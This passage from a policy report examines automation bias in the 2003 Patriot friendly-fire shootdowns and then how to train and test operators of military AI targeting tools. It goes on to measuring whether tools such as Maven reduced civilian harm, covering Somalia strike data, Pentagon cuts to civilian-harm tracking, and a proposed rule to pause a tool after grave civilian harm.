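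### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its crews had much the same job as someone reviewing an AI recommendation, although Patriot is older than today's AI tools and its targets were in the air. Official inquiries looked closely at how the Army had trained the crews.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly had a fault. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

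According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were fully trained. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than the specific threat from Iraq or identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

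The British inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the soldiers who use them.) A well-trained crew could do some checking in a minute but very little in ten seconds.

After this shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that this precaution failed when radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The officer either did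 not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

Patriot's automatic mode was better suited to heavy missile attack than to the war in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, writes that operators had learned "to trust the system's software", which would make sense under such an attack. In Iraq there were nine engagements with enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate could lead to one being shot down. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly.

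Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Army's review of human performance in the shootdowns, found that earlier tests had shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft, but this information did not reach the operators' training. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews could qualify by carrying out a procedure correctly, even if they could not tell when the procedure was wrong.

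According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had also "atrophied". Over the same period, according to Hawley, the Army reduced training and put less experienced people in the crews.

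Training was only one cause of the Tornado's loss. The system's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. A more sceptical crew might have hesitated, but would have had few other sources of information to check.

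The Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second shootdown. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. An inspector who checked only the crews' certificates before the war would have found nothing wrong.

### Patriot and AEGIS

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with AEGIS, the US Navy system that the *Vincennes* carried. Both systems can point out threats for a person to engage or fire by themselves unless a person stops them, but the Army and the Navy used them very differently.

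| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic mode by default, under guidance from 2002 | Human decisions, even when automatic functions are available |
| Who identifies an aircraft | Mainly the software | Several qualified sailors, with the software's help |
| What training emphasised | Speed and trust in the system | Equipment can fail, and sailors are responsible |
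| Best-known disaster | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

The comparison shows that automation bias can come from an organisation's choices as well as from the software or the individual. It is weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because ships and land batteries do different work and there were too few disasters to estimate a failure rate for either.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the case of the *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner, to show that people who have learned to be sceptical of a machine can still misread it under stress. They wrongly assume that AEGIS had identified the plane as civilian, but the crew's mistaken reports that it was descending still support their point.

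A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, and told them to get as many other units as possible to check the contact. If time was short and no correct response came, however, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule may be defensible for a ship that could be seconds from a missile strike, but the law requires the opposite assumption about a person in a town. Courses that teach operators to doubt a tool therefore also have to teach them what to do when they are in doubt.

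### Whether better training is enough

After the shootdowns, a Defense Science Board report quoted by Hawley called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". In 2005 and 2006 the Army prepared a unit to test new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the performance goals. During the test they shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, in circumstances like those of the 2003 shootdowns.

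By 2017 the Army had improved its training somewhat by having trainees practise incidents like those in Iraq and teaching them how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests when events departed from the script.

Hawley came to doubt that anyone could train people adequately for this work. Humans are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. A US general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Simulators help, but they can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which human intervention is most needed.

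Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful and argue that education can reduce biases that many researchers consider innate. The two views partly reflect different tasks. The cadets looked at a new picture every few seconds during a survey that typically took 12 minutes, while a Patriot crew might wait all night for one missile. Reviewers in a targeting cell probably fall in between, with a steady stream of recommendations that are mostly right. Training can teach them what to look for, but it can't give them more time to check each recommendation.

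Training also can't make up for a bad order. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the leadership, not from the operator's bias. Patriot crews worked under that kind of instruction, and some Israeli officers in Gaza have said they did too.

### What states have promised

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department published in 2023, contains the broadest promise on training. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It says that states should train "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand what the systems can and cannot do, well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

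The words "or approve" extend the promise to a commander who signs off a strike without ever touching the software. The declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support systems. But it is not legally binding, and it sets no minimum course length, test or pass mark. It mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a state could follow the text by teaching operators to distrust the tool, even if they then ignored its warnings about civilians.

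A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted more detailed wording. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, says states should train both operators and the chain of command. Training should cover the limits of a weapon's autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use", which comes closer to teaching people when a particular system fails. It also says states should run realistic simulations and act to prevent and mitigate automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, a draft from May 2025 had asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" this bias. The December version no longer mentions detecting the bias, which would be hard to do without testing operators.

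This text would not help much with the tools described here, because it covers only autonomous weapons, and it is also provisional. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the UN talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

Training varies even within one country. West Point teaches every cadet some AI, from basic concepts to applications and "human–machine teaming", and it made humans and machines the theme of its 2024–25 academic year. Kahn and colleagues describe this teaching but do not report how many hours it takes or whether cadets practise catching a tool's mistakes. Use of Maven, meanwhile, grew before formal training had caught up. Legislators in countries that endorsed the declaration can ask for details, since those countries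 also promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out.

### How to tell whether training worked

The 2006 Patriot test shows why attendance records are poor evidence, since that unit had completed its training events. A better test is to give operators an exercise with planted errors and count both the wrong recommendations they accept and the correct ones they reject. In the invented results below, operators review 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong.

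| | Before training | After a lecture on the dangers of AI | After practice with the tool's known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Mistakes in total | 16 | 28 | 12 |

The practice taught operators to tell good recommendations from bad ones, whereas the lecture made them more suspicious of all recommendations. Examiners who counted only the wrong recommendations that operators accepted would find the two equally good. The warning about wrong labels that the Australian cadets heard may have had an effect like the lecture's.

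Examiners should score trainees' responses to strike recommendations separately from their responses to warnings about civilians, because rejecting a correct warning can get civilians killed. The exercise should also include cases in which the tool misses a civilian, such as a child it has not outlined.

Operators check recommendations less carefully when errors are rare. If one recommendation in five is wrong in an exercise, they soon realise that they need to look closely. In real use the share might be one in fifty, and their attention drifts. Some exercises should therefore last a whole shift, contain only a handful of errors and come without notice.

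Short tests are unreliable for judging one person. An operator who catches 70 per cent of errors in the long run will usually catch between 10 and 18 in a test containing 20. A score of 12 therefore doesn't prove there is a problem, and examiners should repeat the test or combine the results of a whole unit before drawing conclusions about a course.

To find out whether the course made the difference, a school can divide each class at random and test half the students before the course and the other half afterwards. Everyone still receives the training, and the comparison avoids most of the problems in the West Point study. Retesting the same people six months later would show how much they had forgotten.

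Operators should also spend part of the exercise with the tool switched off. If their unaided scores fall from year to year, they are losing the ability to check the tool, as Patriot officers did when they stopped practising against aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification where the technology requires it. A major software update is a clear reason to requalify, because users may still be watching for the old version's mistakes.

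An inspector can ask to see the test scores and the version of the software that operators used in the test. The inspector can also ask whether the commanders who approve strikes took the test, and what happened to the people who failed it. If someone who accepted most of the planted errors was reviewing real strikes the next day, the force was not using the test to decide who was fit to review strikes.

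## Measuring whether civilian harm fell

Operators can pass every test while their force kills more civilians than before, for example because it strikes more often or in more crowded places. To find out whether a tool protects civilians, someone has to count the people harmed by strikes and compare that number with how many would probably have been harmed without the tool. No published study appears to have made this comparison and found that an AI targeting tool reduced civilian harm. Claims that these tools spare civilians are based mostly on what the software could do, on exercises and on developers' accounts.

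### What a sound measurement needs

Any comparison depends on knowing which strikes used AI, and armed forces may not know this themselves. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later sent his family a letter of condolence.

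A Central Command spokesperson said both that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in this strike and that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and reports that they do not examine the technology used to choose the target.

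Recording how AI was used in each strike looks feasible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Project Maven, already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. Staff could copy that label into the strike file, along with the software version, the threshold and what the tool contributed. Recording only that AI was used would be too vague, because a program that nominates targets and an alert about nearby civilians could affect harm in opposite ways. The record should also cover cancelled strikes, so that it includes cases such as an alert stopping an attack on a school.

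An assessor needs both harm per strike and total harm, because either can mislead on its own. Suppose 100 strikes kill 50 civilians, and a tool then helps the force strike 100 more targets in empty desert, where no civilians die. Deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but total deaths are still 50 and the original strikes are no safer. Total deaths can also rise simply because the war has spread.

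Someone also has to investigate each allegation, since a low count may only mean that nobody looked. On 1 April 2018 a US strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). It accepted a third civilian death, that of a teenage boy, only in 2025, after outside organisations had supplied information and staff had re-examined the footage. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, published by the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department), includes this update.

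Finally, the comparison has to hold the strike rules constant. In the invented example below, commanders relax the rules at about the time a tool comes into use. The tool makes strikes a quarter less deadly under either set of rules.

| | Strict rules | Loose rules | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 16 deaths in 80 strikes (0.20 each) | 16 deaths in 20 strikes (0.80 each) | 32 deaths in 100 strikes (0.32 each) |
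| After the tool | 3 deaths in 20 strikes (0.15 each) | 108 deaths in 180 strikes (0.60 each) | 111 deaths in 200 strikes (0.56 each) |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the tool had made strikes much deadlier. If commanders had tightened the rules instead, the same mistake could have made a useless tool appear to protect civilians.

Comparing strikes made under the same rules can show whether a tool makes a given kind of strike safer. But if the tool leads commanders to loosen the rules, as may have happened in Gaza, this comparison leaves out what may be the tool's most harmful effect. The total civilian harm in the campaign includes that effect.

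### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to such a comparison in a real war comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared the two years on either side of that date. The Intercept published it in partnership with Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007.

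| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by about half |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up the process, so one would expect more strikes if it worked as intended.

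But a change in the rules could also explain them. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that these factors contributed. Any of them could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

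The rules became looser before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes made under the looser rules. Comparing only those strikes with the later ones would come closer to isolating Maven's effect, but it would leave very few strikes to compare.

The numbers are so small that eight more deaths in the first period would have made the two rates equal, and a single strike can kill more people than that. The difference in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. If one in seven means nine of the 64 strikes, and more than one in five means 32 of the 153, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four with no change in the underlying risk.

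Changes in data collection may also matter. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the information on strikes before 2019. The recorder therefore changed during the "after" period, and a more thorough recorder will find more deaths. The same page estimates that US actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians in Somalia from 2007 to 2025, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison total four years and include at least 104 deaths, more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign, so the comparison probably includes less certain reports. Repeating it with only the better-supported incidents would show whether the rise depends on the less certain reports.

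Official figures alone cannot show whether civilian harm fell. In early 2020 Africa Command still maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only the two civilian casualties it had admitted at El Buur. But its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports from the first half of 2019, which together alleged that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

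The Somalia figures therefore do not prove that Maven caused harm, nor do they support the claim that it reduced harm, since every measure in the table got worse. Maven might have made each strike safer while the looser rules more than cancelled out the benefit, but nobody can tell from these data. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi finds no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

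The comparison is also a poor guide to today's software. Manson's book about Project Maven reports that the project's first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Repeating the exercise with the current version would be harder. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the United States carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and November 2026, but that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The rules have also changed again. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the second Trump administration lowered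 the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

A force could design a much better test in advance. It could introduce a tool one unit at a time, in an order drawn by lot, and compare the units that had the tool with those still waiting, while all of them followed the same rules. Even if the tool cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, a large improvement, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the tool and 900 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. There were 217 strikes in Somalia in four years. There were thousands in the war with Iran, but they are useful here only if someone investigates who died.

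### The US programme for tracking civilian harm

In August 2022, after public scrutiny of civilian deaths in US strikes, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. It called for specialists at each major command, a shared database of incidents, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to provide expertise and collect lessons.

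The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials acted as if he had. The plan's steering committee stopped meeting, commands reassigned their specialists and the Army stopped paying for the database. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring it to run the centre.

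The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon does not let the centre's remaining staff investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

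The database might have solved part of the measurement problem. Its designers meant it to hold incident reports from every command in a standard form, and the centre needed it for three of its nine legal duties. The Army planned to deliver it on 1 October 2025. The DoD Inspector General also found that testers could not use it because of serious problems with its data management and interfaces. The cuts therefore ended the project before the database worked. Even a finished database would show whether AI affects harm only if each entry recorded how the force had used AI.

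The plan also had problems before anyone cut it. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. It recommended setting goals and measures to show the plan's effect, but the Pentagon disagreed. The Pentagon could therefore have completed all 133 actions without learning whether fewer civilians were dying.

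Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. This is plausible, particularly for mistakes that a specialist might have caught, but nobody can say how large the reduction would have been without an outcome measure. One defence official also told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

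### The Pentagon's reasons and reply

The Pentagon has mostly explained the cuts as a change of priorities. Hegseth has made "lethality" a leading aim. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote to the inspector general in December 2025 that the centre and related policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". He expected a review of the centre to finish in January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of the year.

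Colby also denied that the department was breaking the law, arguing that the centre still had full-time staff and that a senior official was still responsible for policy on civilian casualties. The DoD Inspector General did not accept this. The law also requires that official to carry out duties such as making sure that the department records data and investigates allegations in a uniform way. At a hearing in May 2026, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," Army Times (2026) reported.

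Hegseth told Congress the same month that no country "takes more measures" than the United States to minimise civilian casualties. Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* compares the United States with Britain and the Netherlands. It finds that the United States got worse in 2025 on almost every indicator, including public reporting, tracking and investigations, while the Netherlands improved. Britain was the weakest of the three and had no system for tracking the civilians its forces harm. Hegseth could fairly say that the United States does more than some allies, but this does not answer the criticism that it does less than in 2024.

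### Official and independent counts for 2025

The United States is one of very few countries that publish an official count of the civilians their forces kill. Singh and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters that it counted 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, up from two killed and two injured in 2024. All the 2025 casualties came from three strikes during a seven-week air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen.

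| Source | Civilians killed in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | Three strikes in Yemen, with 15 more incidents under assessment |
| Airwars | At least 224 | At least 30 incidents in the Yemen campaign |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | The Yemen campaign |
| The Intercept | More than 120 | US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific |

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives the first independent figure for Yemen, and The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) gives the second.

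The Pentagon and Airwars broadly agree about the strikes that both have examined. For the attack on the port of Ras Isa, the Pentagon counts 80 dead and Airwars at least 84. For a strike in Sanaa, the Pentagon counts five, more than Airwars' first estimate of three or four. Most of the gap between their totals therefore comes from incidents that the Pentagon has not accepted. Even if Airwars' list includes all 15 incidents that the Pentagon is still assessing, at least 12 others on the list are neither accepted nor under assessment.

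Airwars had referred all three accepted strikes to the military. Because the areas were contested, the units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, and relied on intelligence, images and public sources. The table in the official report lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in the Saada strike, but the text below it swaps the two numbers. The table is presumably right, because the stated total of 153 is correct only if 68 people died. The entries for the three strikes do not mention whether AI was involved.

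A count of civilian casualties depends on who qualifies as a civilian. A force that treats everyone it targets as a combatant can record no civilian casualties, however many of those people it kills. In the boat attacks, the administration says the people on board were "narcoterrorists", and the Pentagon recorded no civilian casualties. The Intercept counts the dead as civilians and reports that a senior officer told a classified briefing that some may have been victims of human trafficking.

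The official count for 2026 will have to cover the war with Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from 28 February to the first ceasefire on 8 April. Cooper also said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Ten months after the Yemen strikes, Central Command still had 15 incidents to assess. At that pace, most of the reports from Iran could remain open for years, and nobody could use the official figures to judge how AI targeting tools affected civilian harm.

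### What the evidence for AI tools has measured

The most striking recent figure in favour of AI in this field measures speed. Staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence built an AI assistant that analyses data about civilians in an area of operations. The Intercept reported that, in an Army training exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 per cent.

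This could protect civilians if it gave commanders assessments for strikes that would otherwise have had none, which is a real possibility when so few specialists remain. But the figure does not show whether the assistant found the right schools and clinics, or whether anyone changed a plan because of it. A fairer test would give specialists and the assistant the same area, compare the sites each missed, and record how often commanders moved, delayed or cancelled a strike. The centre's staff also used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of civilian life. A defence official called the tool a "better layer of protection", but that is an opinion from inside the department rather than a measurement.

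Civilian harm can fall measurably without AI. CNA reported a 20 per cent reduction in Afghanistan. That was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the war may have contributed. But the figure does measure an outcome for civilians, which is missing from the claims for AI tools.

The lack of such a study does not show that the tools fail to reduce civilian harm. The forces that use them hold most of the data and could commission a study. Until they do, legislators should treat any claim that a tool has reduced civilian harm as unproven, and ask which strikes the developer compared.

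### Pausing a tool after grave harm

Collecting enough data to judge a tool could take years, and a serious fault might kill many people in the meantime. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes that Congress require the relevant system to be automatically suspended for a time in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the public would receive an explanation of the system's role.

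The idea comes from software engineering. Some companies set an "error budget", an agreed level of failure for a service. When the service exceeds it, engineers stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem. The Red Cross has recommended a less automatic approach, in which forces review operations afterwards and re-test or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about reliability, safety or legal compliance. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to strike. Hudson calls this a start, but the bill would not require a pause.

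The Minab strike is a good argument for such a rule. If a school was on the target list partly because of an old database entry, other civilian sites might have been on it because of entries of the same age. US forces still went on to strike thousands more targets.

Pausing a tool protects civilians only if its replacement is safer. Staff who went back to working by hand might make more mistakes, and if they had to switch off the whole platform, they could also lose its checks for nearby schools and hospitals. A narrower suspension would avoid this. After a strike like the one in Minab, a force could stop attacking fixed targets from the old list until someone had re-verified them, but keep the warnings about civilians switched on. Hudson's wording, which covers comparable missions, would allow such a suspension.

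Choosing what should trigger a pause is harder. A trigger based on a fixed number of deaths would not distinguish mistakes from harm that a commander had foreseen and judged proportionate. A large gap between predicted and actual deaths would be a better sign that something had gone wrong with the tool or the intelligence. Planners might inflate their predictions to avoid a pause, but more strikes would then need senior officers' approval.

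An enemy could invent casualties to halt a useful system, so someone has to judge quickly whether the evidence is credible. The command that carried out the strike should not be the judge, because it has a reason not to admit killing civilians if doing so means losing a valued tool. Even without that incentive, Africa Command took a year to acknowledge any civilian deaths at El Buur. An independent office could decide within days, using strike footage, satellite images and reports from groups such as Airwars, but it would need far more staff than the one person left on Central Command's team.

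The reviewers would also need a record of AI use, which the military could not produce for the strike that killed al-Rawi. Without one, they could not tell which system to suspend or which other strikes to re-examine.
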